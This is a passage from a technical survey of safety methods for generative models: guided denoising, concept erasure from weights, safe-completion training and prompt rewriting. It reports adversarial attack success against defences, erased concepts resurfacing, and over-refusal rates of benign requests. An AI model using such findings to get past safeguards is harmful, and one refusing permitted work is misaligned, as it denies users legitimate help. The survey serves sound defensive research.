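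**Safety-aware denoising.** Text diffusion models start from a fully masked or random text and fill in or revise many positions at each step. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, adapt a rule from image generation that they call SAD:

safe prediction = model's prediction + b × (model's prediction − unsafe prediction)

The unsafe prediction is what a model trained only on unsafe texts would predict, and b is the odds that the current draft leads to an unsafe text. If both values are exact, the safe prediction is the model's prediction conditioned on the text being safe. Suppose a draft has a 20% chance of leading to an unsafe text, so b is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the model's probability for a word is 60% and the unsafe prediction is 90%, the safe prediction is 0.6 + 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.9), or 52.5%.

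The rule is more sensitive to prediction errors when most completions are unsafe. If 80% are unsafe, b is 4, and an error of 2 percentage points in the unsafe prediction becomes an error of 8 points in the result. Yusuf and colleagues assume that unsafe texts are a small part of the training data and recommend retraining where they aren't. By the same arithmetic, a prompt whose completions are mostly harmful is a hard case for SAD even if most of the training data are safe.

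In practice, SAD estimates the unsafe prediction using 500 to 1,000 examples, replaces b with a rough approximation, and acts only in the early steps. It reduced unsafe outputs on malicious prompts from 38.4% to 32.6% with one model. Yusuf and colleagues stress that SAD is "not a safety certificate".

Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (October 2026) introduced SADDER, a more selective version of SAD, in *The Tokens Strike Back*. It compares the model's internal state at each position with the average states for harmful and safe answers, and applies SAD's correction only where the state is closer to the harmful average. They tested it on LLaDA-8B-Base, the text diffusion model with an unsafe rate of 38.6%, using 600 prompts likely to produce toxic text. They measured perplexity with a separate model, GPT-2 Large, and a high value suggests garbled output.

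| Method | Unsafe outputs | Perplexity on harmful prompts | Perplexity on benign prompts | Model runs per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.6% | 21.1 | 17.5 | 32 |
| SAD | 32.4% | 29.3 | 30.0 | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 42.1 | 18.4 | 32 |
| CSD | 22.4% | 225 | 21.6 | 62 |
| Best-of-8 | 19.0% | 20.5 | 19.5 | 256 |

CSD, an alternative method that edits the internal state directly, appears safer than SADDER, but its perplexity on harmful prompts is 225, and some of its "safe" outputs are probably safe because they make little sense. SADDER leaves benign text almost unchanged, but it doubles perplexity on harmful prompts and still produces unsafe text three times in ten.

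Best-of-8 had the lowest unsafe rate and kept the text fluent, but it needed eight times as many model runs. Its outputs were still unsafe 19% of the time, probably because of scoring errors and prompts that produce almost only harmful outputs, the same problems that limited Dutt and colleagues' filters.

The ranking isn't stable. On a second set of prompts, SAD had a lower unsafe rate than SADDER (27.1% versus 29.9%). On another model, UDLM, SADDER cut the rate from 68.5% to 45.9%, while best-of-N didn't improve it with three, five or eight draws.

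**Barrier functions.** None of these diffusion methods guarantees a safe output. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) offers a guarantee when a formula h defines safety, with h ≥ 0 for safe outputs. Sampling starts from random noise, which almost never meets this condition, so the method relaxes the condition at first and tightens it as the picture or path takes shape. At each step, the sampler makes the smallest correction that keeps the draft within the current limit.

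Suppose the initial noise has h = −10, and the lower limit on h starts there and rises by 1 at each of ten steps. After the first step, h must be at least −9. If the model's own step brings h to −8, the sampler does nothing. If it brings h only to −9.5, the sampler corrects it to −9. After the tenth step the limit is zero, so the output is safe. Most corrections happen early, when the draft is still mostly noise and a change disturbs little detail. Gadginmath and colleagues report that every output met its constraints in tests on images, physical simulations and robot movements.

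The guarantee depends on how accurately h measures harm. Distance from an obstacle is easy to write as a formula, but for an abusive image h would have to be a trained classifier, and the guarantee would cover only the classifier's output, not whether the image is actually abusive. Making the smallest correction at each step also may not produce the safe distribution closest to the learned one. Conditioning on safety would discard most drafts that were heading for harm, but the barrier keeps all of them and moves them just inside the limit, much as late blocking keeps opening A.

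### Secure code that also works

Code is a better test of guidance because evaluators can run it. They need to check both that it works and that it is secure, since a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities. Hu and colleagues cite CodeGuard+, a 2024 study of constrained decoding for secure code, which found that measuring security alone can greatly exaggerate the benefit of a defence. One leading method made code more secure but less often correct.

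Simply asking for secure code barely helped in Blain and Noiseux's tests. *Co-decoding* instead pairs the main model with a small expert trained on secure code. In a method called CoSec+, the expert proposes each token, and the decoder accepts it if this ratio exceeds 0.3:

main model's probability for the token / expert's probability for the token

Otherwise the decoder takes its token from the main model. Hu and colleagues point out that this rule favours the expert's token when the expert is less confident. Suppose the main model gives the proposed token a probability of 5%. If the expert gives it 90%, the ratio is 0.06 and the decoder rejects it. If the expert gives it only 10%, the ratio is 0.5 and the decoder accepts it. The expert therefore interferes most on unfamiliar code, where its predictions are least reliable.

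Their method, CoGate, uses the expert only when its probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens. They tested it on CWEval, which runs each program to check that it works and avoids a particular weakness. With ten attempts per task, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's score rose from 41.0% to 56.8%, compared with 44.2% for CoSec+. With one attempt, it rose from 13.6% to 19.8%, so about four in five programs were still broken, insecure or both.

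Most of this gain would not have shown up if security and correctness had been scored separately. The same model went from 69.6% to 70.5% on a test of security alone, and from 70.2% to 70.9% on a test of correctness alone. For StarCoder-1B, one version of CoGate lowered the security score from 40.9% to 37.7% but raised the combined score from 27.9% to 33.3%. Part of the difference arises because the security test uses types of weakness that the expert saw in training, while CWEval uses unfamiliar ones. Hu and colleagues also chose CoGate's threshold by its combined score on held-out CWEval tasks, which may favour it over CoSec+.

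### How failure shows

Broken fluency is the easiest failure to spot if evaluators measure it on the prompts where guidance acts. CSD's perplexity was close to normal on benign prompts, so measuring it there did not reveal the damage on other prompts. Images need a similar check because common safety classifiers often rate meaningless noise as safe, as Kil and colleagues found, and a method that destroys the picture can therefore score very well. They use a vision-language model that can also label an image "not relevant" to its prompt.

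The scorer can also fail to detect harm. Yusuf and colleagues tested several defences on Dream-Instruct, a text diffusion model, against an attack that surrounds the gaps in a text with harmful content. According to one judge, a defence called DiffuGuard reduced successful attacks from 82% to 33%. According to another, the share of unsafe responses rose slightly, from 81% to 84%. Both judges read the complete responses. Perplexity reached 537 under the defence.

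The risk is greater if the same classifier guides the model and grades the result, because guidance can steer the model toward harmful text that the classifier misses. Welbl and colleagues used different classifiers for guidance and grading. They also found that after strong detoxification, people often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained, so a lower score at that stage may not mean less toxic text.

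Guidance can also change the answers to benign prompts. In a test of excessive caution, unmodified Dream-Instruct refused 55.5% of 250 safe requests. DiffuGuard raised the refusal rate to 64.1%. A version of SADDER that applies SAD everywhere in its first steps lowered it to 17.9%, but the share of harmful answers to a matching set of unsafe requests rose from 0% to 6.9%.

When SAD guided LLaDA-Instruct on adversarial prompts, refusals fell from 87.4% to 6.6%, while the rate of successful attacks hardly changed, from 4.6% to 4.2%. The model may have given safe and useful answers, or text too garbled to count as either a refusal or a successful attack, and someone would have to read the outputs to find out which.

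## Erasing a concept from the model's weights

Guided decoding works only while someone runs it, so a user who downloads an open model can switch it off. *Concept erasure* edits the weights instead, so that the model no longer generates a chosen concept, such as nudity, a living artist's style or information about dangerous viruses.

Retraining the model on cleaner data instead is expensive and may not work well. Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open image model, took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on data without most explicit images. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) gave it 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and it still generated 417 images with exposed body parts. The earlier version 1.4 generated 796, but only 134 after they erased "nudity" from it with a short round of extra training.

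Many erasure methods redirect the unwanted concept to an *anchor*, another concept that takes its place. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, write the general objective as a sum to minimise:

difference(edited model on the target, original model on the anchor) + λ × difference(edited model on other concepts, original model on other concepts)

If the target is "church" and the anchor is "building", the first term makes the edited model respond to "church" as the original responded to "building". The second term is meant to keep everything else the same, and λ sets its importance. The two aims conflict because a model uses many of the same weights to draw churches and monasteries. Developers can't list every other concept, so they protect a sample and have to check what happens to the rest.

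### Dividing by the concept's likelihood

Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), starts from the distribution that the edited model should have:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

Here P(x) is the original model's probability of an image x when it has no prompt, P(c | x) is how likely the image is to match the concept c, and η is the strength of the erasure. Suppose the model produces three kinds of picture equally often, and we erase "church" with η = 1:

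| Picture | Chance that it matches "church" | Original | Conditioning on "not a church" | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 90% | 33% | 5% | 1% |
| Town hall | 10% | 33% | 45% | 9% |
| Beach | 1% | 33% | 50% | 90% |

Both changes nearly eliminate churches, but conditioning treats the town hall and the beach almost alike, while ESD makes the beach ten times as likely as the town hall because the beach looks less like a church. ESD therefore moves further from the learned distribution than removing the concept requires.

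To turn the formula into a training rule, we first apply Bayes' rule, P(c | x) = P(x | c) × P(c) / P(x), and take logarithms:

log P_new(x) = log P(x) − η × [log P(x | c) − log P(x)] + constant

A diffusion model doesn't output these probabilities. However, its noise estimate e shows, up to a scale factor, how to change an image to raise its log-probability. Replacing each log-probability with the matching noise estimate gives the ESD update:

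e_new(c) = e(no prompt) − η × [e(c) − e(no prompt)]

The bracketed term is what the word "church" contributes to the estimate. Ordinary prompting adds this contribution, and ESD subtracts it. The substitution is only approximate for partly generated images.

ESD trains the subtraction into the weights once, whereas Safe Latent Diffusion subtracts a similar term on every run. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy for 1,000 steps. At each step, the second copy partly denoises an image for the prompt "church". The frozen copy estimates the remaining noise with and without the prompt, and training moves the second copy's estimate towards the combination above. The developer needs only the concept's name and no pictures.

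The choice of weights to train also matters. In *cross-attention* layers, the words of the prompt influence the picture, so training only these layers mainly affects prompts that name the concept. That suits an artist's style. Nudity often appears when the prompt doesn't mention it, so for nudity Gandikota and colleagues trained the other layers. They measured the effect of the strength setting on both nudity and pictures of ordinary objects:

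| Strength η | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from 83% to 92% loses almost five times as much accuracy. Erasing whole classes of objects was less reliable. An image classifier recognised 74% of the original model's churches and still recognised 54% after erasure, because the model sometimes removed only the crosses and kept the buildings.

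### Solving for the edit directly

ESD has to train the model separately for each concept. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate the new weights in under a minute with no training. Their method, UCE, edits only the matrices in the cross-attention layers that multiply each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. If W_old is one of these matrices, the new matrix W minimises:

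Σ over erased concepts ‖W c − W_old a‖² + Σ over preserved concepts ‖W p − W_old p‖²

Here c is the embedding of an erased concept, a that of its anchor, and p that of a concept to preserve. For an artist's name, the anchor might be "art". For nudity, it is an empty prompt. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, so it has an exact solution:

W = (Σ W_old a cᵀ + Σ W_old p pᵀ) × (Σ c cᵀ + Σ p pᵀ)⁻¹

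The solution protects the concepts listed for preservation but can change the outputs for others. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the original layer outputs the first of them. We want to erase (1, 0), whose output is 1, by giving it an anchor's output of 0, and to preserve (0.6, 0.8), whose output is 0.6. To meet both requirements exactly, the new layer must output 0.75 times the second number. The output for an unlisted concept at (0.8, 0.6) then falls from 0.8 to 0.45, and for another at (0, 1) it rises from 0 to 0.75.

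Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so a single matrix can satisfy more requirements at once, but there is still a limit. Gandikota and colleagues started with 1,000 artists, erased some and preserved the others. With 100 erased, the model's images matched ordinary prompts almost as well as before, scoring 30.1 against 31.3. With 500 erased, the score fell to 21.1 and image quality collapsed. The researchers suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to draw well. Another possible reason is that no single matrix can come close to satisfying so many requirements.

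### Erasing knowledge from a language model

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) apply the idea behind ESD to text in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*. Their method, ELM, has three main aims. The model should no longer show the erased knowledge (*innocence*), should keep its other abilities (*specificity*), and should still write fluently when someone asks about the erased topic (*seamlessness*).

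ELM uses the model to recognise its own expertise. It puts one of two introductions before a text, such as "written by an expert in bioweapons" or "written by a novice", and compares the probabilities that the model then gives to the text:

P_new(text) ∝ P(text) × [P(text | novice) / P(text | expert)]^η

Suppose the model gives a precise technical term a 60% probability as the next word and a vague phrase 40%. After the expert introduction, the probabilities are 80% and 20%, and after the novice introduction, 10% and 90%. With η = 1, the term's weight becomes 0.6 × 0.1/0.8 = 0.075 and the phrase's becomes 0.4 × 0.9/0.2 = 1.8. After rescaling, the term has a probability of 4%.

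ELM trains small add-on matrices in the model's early layers to reproduce these probabilities on texts about the dangerous topic and the original probabilities on other texts. Without training on the other texts, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr scored 23.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Smaller models also need training to write fluently about the erased topic.

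The full method did much better. The table shows accuracy before and after erasure on MMLU and on WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP too.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4% → 29.7% | 44.3% → 27.2% | 58.5% → 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.3% → 32.2% | 46.7% → 27.2% | 63.7% → 61.6% |
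| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% → 33.1% | 61.8% → 27.1% | 80.8% → 78.4% |

An older method, RMU, which disrupts the model's internal state on dangerous topics, did about as well on Zephyr, with 30.5% on biosecurity and 57.5% on MMLU. The main difference was that Zephyr stayed more fluent after ELM. Measured by a separate model, the perplexity of Zephyr's answers to the hazardous questions was 6.0 before erasure, 10.9 after ELM and 24.8 after RMU.

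But fluent answers can still be nonsense. When Gandikota and colleagues asked the edited Zephyr about using two families of virus in vaccine development, its reply began "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant." Erasure had also removed an answer that a legitimate researcher might need.

Erasing a concept can lower a model's MMLU score slightly while lowering its accuracy on related topics much more. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter and guns, and then tested the models on neighbouring ones, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. With ELM, the small model Gemma-2-2B kept 89% of its original MMLU score but only 54% of its accuracy on neighbouring topics. Llama-3.1-8B kept 98% and 71%.

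Their own method, PISCES, is more selective. It breaks the vectors stored in a model's weights into simpler features, finds those that promote words about the concept, reverses them and rebuilds the vectors. On Gemma, it kept 84% of the model's accuracy on neighbouring topics and erased the target concept slightly better than ELM. PISCES worked best for concepts with clear features, such as golf, and worse for uranium, whose features were less clear. It also needs a separate network to find the features, and training one takes a lot of compute if none already exists for the model.

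### Choosing what takes the concept's place

How much erasing a concept damages its neighbours depends partly on the anchor. Early methods used the same neutral anchor for every target, usually an empty prompt or "a photo". *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tested this choice on 25 concepts in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles. The researchers erased one concept at a time, then generated 500 images of each of the 25 to see what else had changed.

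Redirecting "English springer", a breed of spaniel, to an empty prompt also made the model worse at drawing closely related dogs. Its drawings of trucks and most other unrelated things hardly changed. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes, which the original model drew correctly only about 60% of the time and which got worse after almost any concept was erased. Evaluators should therefore include concepts that a model draws unreliably even before erasure.

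They then compared seven anchors for one concept in each group. A synonym left the neighbours intact but didn't erase the target well. Unrelated anchors damaged the neighbours as much as the empty prompt did. The best anchor was a close relative that wasn't a synonym, such as a Clumber spaniel for the springer or a moving van for a garbage truck. This is probably because turning one spaniel into another takes a smaller change to the weights than turning a spaniel into a generic picture, and the model also uses those weights to draw the other dogs.

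Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with ten concepts and five types of anchor. Distant anchors suppressed the target strongly but did the most damage, and anchors that overlapped with the target suppressed it least. The best compromise was a "sibling", which belongs to the same category as the target but lacks its defining features.

Bui and colleagues' method, AGE, searches for such an anchor during training. It looks for a concept whose picture differs from the target's but which the edit would disturb, since that suggests a close relative. They compared it with other methods by erasing five of ten object classes at once:

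| Method | Images of erased classes without the object | Images of kept classes with the right object |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.0% | 78.0% |
| UCE | 100% | 23.4% |
| ESD | 95.5% | 41.2% |
| AGE | 98.1% | 73.6% |

UCE completely erased the target classes but also ruined most of the classes it should have kept. When its developers erased these same ten classes one at a time, accuracy on the others didn't fall. Results for a single erased concept are therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform after several are erased.

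A close anchor also has the drawback that users may not notice the substitution. Someone who asks for a springer spaniel could mistake a Clumber spaniel for one, but would notice if they got a picture of a beach.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

A model that no longer draws a church when asked may still be able to draw one. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish *avoidance*, which steers the model away from the concept when a prompt names it, from *destruction*, which makes the model unlikely to generate the concept whatever the prompt. They classify UCE and ESD as avoidance. *Gradient ascent*, which trains a model to be bad at generating the concept, is closer to destruction. So is STEREO, which searches for prompts that still produce the concept and trains the model against them.

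The two kinds of method behave differently as the edit gets stronger. With gradient ascent, the model tends to settle on one consistent replacement, as we would expect if the prompt still steers it toward the concept but it can only generate something similar. With ESD, the replacements vary more. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this test can misclassify a method, because avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement.

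Every method looked successful when the prompt simply named the concept, with a classifier recognising it in less than 5% of images. They differed much more on unrelated concepts:

| Method | Accuracy on the erased concept | Accuracy on unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD, cross-attention layers | 3.6% | 71.3% |
| ESD, other layers | 1.0% | 70.4% |
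| STEREO | 0.0% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |

RECE, which is related to UCE, repeats the calculation to remove what earlier edits missed. Before editing, the model scored about 78% on the concepts that Lu and colleagues erased. Avoidance therefore seems to lower accuracy on unrelated concepts by a few points, and destruction by about 25. With so few methods, we can't tell whether destruction has to lower accuracy this much or whether these two methods are just crude.

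### Side effects on the rest of the picture

Tests that use simple prompts can miss damage that appears when a prompt combines several things. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) introduced the SEE benchmark, which combines 79 everyday objects with three sizes, three colours and three materials. Any of these attributes can be left out, which gives 64 prompts per object, such as "a small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. They generated four images per prompt and used four image-recognition models to check what each image showed.

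The unedited model was right 92% of the time on concepts that the edits should have preserved. After erasure, accuracy fell to between 53% and 68%, depending on the method and the checker. UCE preserved the most. Losses were largest for concepts similar to the target. With every method, erasing "blue couch" left the model unable to draw a blue chair. The edited models also still produced the targets and their variants in 23% to 35% of cases.

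Properties of the erased object also moved to other things in the picture. Saha and colleagues used prompts such as "a wooden bench and a bird". The unedited model wrongly gave the first object's property to the second about 35% of the time, and the rate rose to between 52% and 62% after erasure. In one example, the edited model left out the bench and drew a wooden bird.

These losses are much larger than Bui and colleagues' finding of mostly local damage would suggest. This may be partly because SEE's prompts are harder. A model that draws a plain bus correctly can still fail on a large green metallic one. The checkers are also AI models and may make more mistakes on unusual objects. Whatever the cause, a developer whose users write detailed prompts should test with similar prompts.

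### Broad categories and many concepts

Most of these experiments erased something narrow, such as a breed of dog or an artist, but safety rules usually concern broad categories. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that existing methods treat a category such as violence as a single concept, even though it includes bloodshed, gunfights and riots, which look very different from one another. In their examples, earlier methods removed the blood but left the gunfights and riots.

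Zhang and colleagues swapped layers from an erased model into the original, one at a time, to see which ones suppressed the concept. For "corgi", a few layers accounted for most of the suppression. For "dog", the effect was spread over many layers, and the success of the erasure depended more on the anchor.

Cai and colleagues represent a category with several *prototypes*. They generate pairs of pictures with and without the concept, measure how each pair differs, and group similar differences together. Each group becomes a prototype, and the model steers away from the one closest to the user's prompt. This happens at run time and leaves the weights alone, so it has the same weakness as other guided decoding when users hold the weights. They compared it with three methods that do edit the weights, using a detector that flags inappropriate images:

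| Method | Violence | Illegal activity | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 40.1% | 19.4% | 35.6% |
| ESD | 6.3% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| RECE | 14.2% | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| TRCE | 6.2% | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| Prototypes | 5.8% | 5.5% | 5.2% |

The gap is smaller than you would expect from their argument. On violence, ESD is within a percentage point of the prototypes, and TRCE, which edits the weights, is nearly as good overall. ESD fails mainly on illegal activity, where it barely reduced the rate. That category may be the hardest to depict, since a photograph of someone carrying a television could show a burglary or a house move.

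Erasing many concepts at once is a separate problem. MACE can erase up to 100 by training a small add-on for each and merging them with a calculation like UCE's. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that MACE takes a lot of computation and doesn't work for autoregressive image models, which build a picture piece by piece as a language model builds text. UCE can work on these models if they have the right kind of cross-attention layers. *Empty SPACE* (2026) extends UCE with a repeated calculation that also sets many of the edited weights to zero.

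Erased concepts can resurface, although the ESD paper presented erasure as permanent. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) points out that research has paid little attention to whether erasure lasts. Lu and colleagues found that an erasure method could pass one kind of audit and fail another. A low score on prompts that name the concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is gone. Developers should run several kinds of audit before publishing a model's weights.

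### When erasure suits the problem

An edit to the weights applies to every user and every request, which is an advantage when nobody should ever get the concept from this model. A picture-book app for children has no use for nudity, and a company's customer-service chatbot has no use for advanced virology. Wrongly blocking a request does little harm in these cases, so the developer can accept a strong edit and some damage to neighbouring concepts. Erasure is also one of the few options for a developer who releases weights, because users can remove a filter.

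Erasure suits a general-purpose model less well, because the same content can be harmful in one request and necessary in another. Erasing violence would spoil a history teacher's picture of a battle as well as a threat against a neighbour. Erasing nudity could affect medical illustrations and copies of Renaissance paintings. In language models, knowledge that could help an attacker overlaps with knowledge that protects people, as in the vaccine question. A developer could erase a narrower concept, but the results for neighbouring topics suggest that current methods aren't that precise.

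Some harms have no concept to erase. The flaw in the C code is a missing overflow check, and a model with `malloc` erased couldn't write the correct version either. In the paracetamol case, the model needs both the adult's dose and the child's. Harms like these call for a method that responds to the particular request, such as guided decoding or rewriting the prompt.

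## Steering toward a benign but less typical output

A safety method must replace the harmful output with something else, such as a refusal, only the safe part of an answer, or the nearest harmless version of what the user wanted. When harmful outputs are typical for a prompt, these replacements are all unusual under the learned distribution. A developer can make them likely by changing the prompt, the model's internal state or its training.

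### Refusing or answering in part

Suppose someone asks how to wire a battery so that it reliably ignites a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* points out that a question like this could come from someone preparing a fireworks display or a school project, or from someone building explosives. A flat refusal is safe but useless to the display organiser. A model might instead give a partial answer, explaining what determines whether an igniter fires and referring the user to the manufacturer's data sheet, but leaving out the numbers. The nearest harmless version might be the same calculation for a lamp. It would most resemble the request, but it could also include part of the dangerous method.

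Developers have usually trained models to judge the request and then either answer in full or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) showed that this judgment can depend on wording. They gave OpenAI's o3 two versions of the pyrotechnics question that asked for the same facts. o3 gave a full calculation and recommended components when the question read like a physics exercise, but refused when it began by asking how to light the charge at a distance.

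Given the exercise version, GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with a method called *safe completion*, instead declined to give currents, resistances or a misfire probability, and explained why. It then pointed to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to write a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers. A professional with a data sheet could do much of the job with that template.

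Safe-completion training has two stages. First, a reasoning model reads the written safety policy and chooses between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. A judge model discards unsafe examples, and the developer trains the new model on the rest with the policy text removed. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer according to:

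reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Helpfulness can be direct, by doing the task, or indirect, by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. Here are some invented scores for the pyrotechnics question:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
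| General guidance | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The formula gives a flat refusal almost no reward, as intended. But the highest reward goes to an answer that slightly breaks the policy. Yuan and colleagues describe the policy as a strict constraint, although multiplying the scores lets helpfulness make up for a small violation. How often this happens depends on how sharply the safety score falls for borderline answers.

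OpenAI also changed the policy, which now depends on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not a usable procedure. Intent still matters in clear cases. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information it would give other users.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. They generated four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on *dual-use* prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest, though slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with illicit activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones,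 but the two models differ in much more than safety training.

The gains in helpfulness are harder to interpret. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion version scored more than one point higher on a four-point scale. A flat refusal scores 1 and general safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point by adding a little advice to every refusal. The averages also include only safe answers, so each model's average is based on a different set.

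A test with human reviewers is more convincing, because they never saw OpenAI's policy. They compared how the two matched models answered 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

Unsafe answers also seem to become less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This is consistent with a model that errs by giving too much general guidance rather than by giving full instructions.

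For ambiguous requests, this evidence favours partial answers over flat refusals. But Yuan and colleagues note that attackers often start with a general discussion and then push for materials, quantities or code, so developers should test whole conversations as well as single answers.

### Rewriting the request

An image generator can't explain its reasons or give half an answer, so it needs a harmless picture to put in place of the harmful one. SPOT, the method by Lee and colleagues that changes only risky prompts, looks for a safer prompt close to the original. It leaves the image model alone and works in five steps:

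1. **Score the prompt.** A language model chooses between A for safe and B for unsafe. The risk is B's share of their combined probability. If A has a probability of 20% and B 60%, the risk is 0.75.
2. **Propose rewrites.** The language model writes 16 alternatives, with instructions to keep the main subjects, composition, background and style and to edit only the unsafe parts.
3. **Rank the candidates.** SPOT gives each one, including the original, a cost for straying from the original and for being risky, and picks the cheapest. It repeats the search from there for up to three rounds and stops once the risk is 0.05 or less.
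4. **Generate a picture** from the chosen prompt.
5. **Check the picture.** A second model, which can read images, gives it a risk score in the same way. If the risk is above 0.05, SPOT starts again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The cost in step 3 is:

cost = angle from the original prompt + 20 × (risk − 0.05, or zero if that is negative)

The angle, in radians, is between the two prompts' embeddings, so prompts with similar meanings should have a small angle. Here is one round with invented numbers:

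| Prompt | Angle | Risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A soldier bleeding to death in a snowy trench (original) | 0 | 0.60 | 11.0 |
| A wounded soldier in a snowy trench | 0.3 | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| A tired soldier in a snowy trench | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| A snowy field | 1.1 | 0.01 | 1.1 |

SPOT chooses the tired soldier. Each 0.01 of risk above the limit adds the same penalty as an angle of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, so a small excess of risk outweighs a fairly large change in meaning. If the developer raised the limit to 0.10, SPOT would choose the wounded soldier, with a penalty of 0.3. A prompt that already meets the limit has a penalty of zero, so no rewrite can have a lower one.

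The final check is necessary because the prompt's score only roughly predicts whether the picture will pass. When Lee and colleagues generated pictures from 1,000 unsafe prompts without rewriting them, only 4.4% passed, though nine of the ten from the lowest-scoring prompts did. Searching with the prompt score therefore finds promising candidates quickly, and it cut the average time per prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 1.93 seconds to 0.38.

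For about 3.6% of prompts, every attempt failed the check. SPOT then returns the last picture anyway. In an app used by children, returning nothing would be better.

The table compares SPOT with other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The harmful prompts come from I2P, the set of 4,703 prompts that Gandikota and colleagues used to test concept erasure. Two detectors that SPOT doesn't use classified the pictures as inappropriate or not. The other columns come from 3,000 ordinary captions. FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and higher is better.

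| Method | Inappropriate pictures | FID, ordinary prompts | CLIP score, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 36% | 32.34 | 33.42 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) | 19% | 36.29 | 32.21 |
| ESD | 25% | 34.41 | 27.21 |
| UCE | 30% | 46.12 | 31.84 |
| VALOR | 18% | 32.61 | 33.28 |
| SPOT | 6% | 32.46 | 33.36 |

SPOT had the fewest inappropriate pictures and hardly changed the results for ordinary prompts. SLD, which steers away from unsafe content during generation, roughly halved the inappropriate rate and only modestly worsened the results for ordinary prompts. UCE reduced inappropriate pictures the least and worsened FID the most. ESD had a respectable FID, but its CLIP score fell by more than six points, so its pictures matched ordinary prompts less closely. The comparison probably disadvantages ESD and UCE, which erase chosen concepts, because I2P covers seven broad categories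 of harm.

VALOR also rewrites prompts and checks pictures. It preserved ordinary results almost as well as SPOT but left three times as many inappropriate pictures, so a method that leaves harmless prompts alone won't necessarily fix the harmful ones.

SPOT left 97.7% of ordinary prompts unchanged, so its scores on them are little evidence of how good its rewrites are. It rewrote about 92% of unsafe prompts, but the table doesn't show whether the new pictures were close to what users wanted. A picture of a tired soldier doesn't help a history teacher who wants to show the suffering in a trench, even if the angle between the two prompts is small. A better test would be to tell the people who wrote such prompts that SPOT had changed their request, and then have them judge the pictures.

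The rewrites may not be the nearest safe prompts either. Running SPOT on them a second time changed about 22% of them, and it would have changed none if they were already the nearest.

### Adding a vector to the model's internal state

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without changing the prompt or the weights. As a language model processes a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers called an activation. To find a steering vector for politeness, a developer can run the model on one group of prompts that elicit polite answers and another that suppress them. The developer then averages each group's activations at one layer and subtracts the second average from the first. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling it to length 1.

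During generation, the software adds the vector to the activation at that layer:

new activation = activation + α × n × vector

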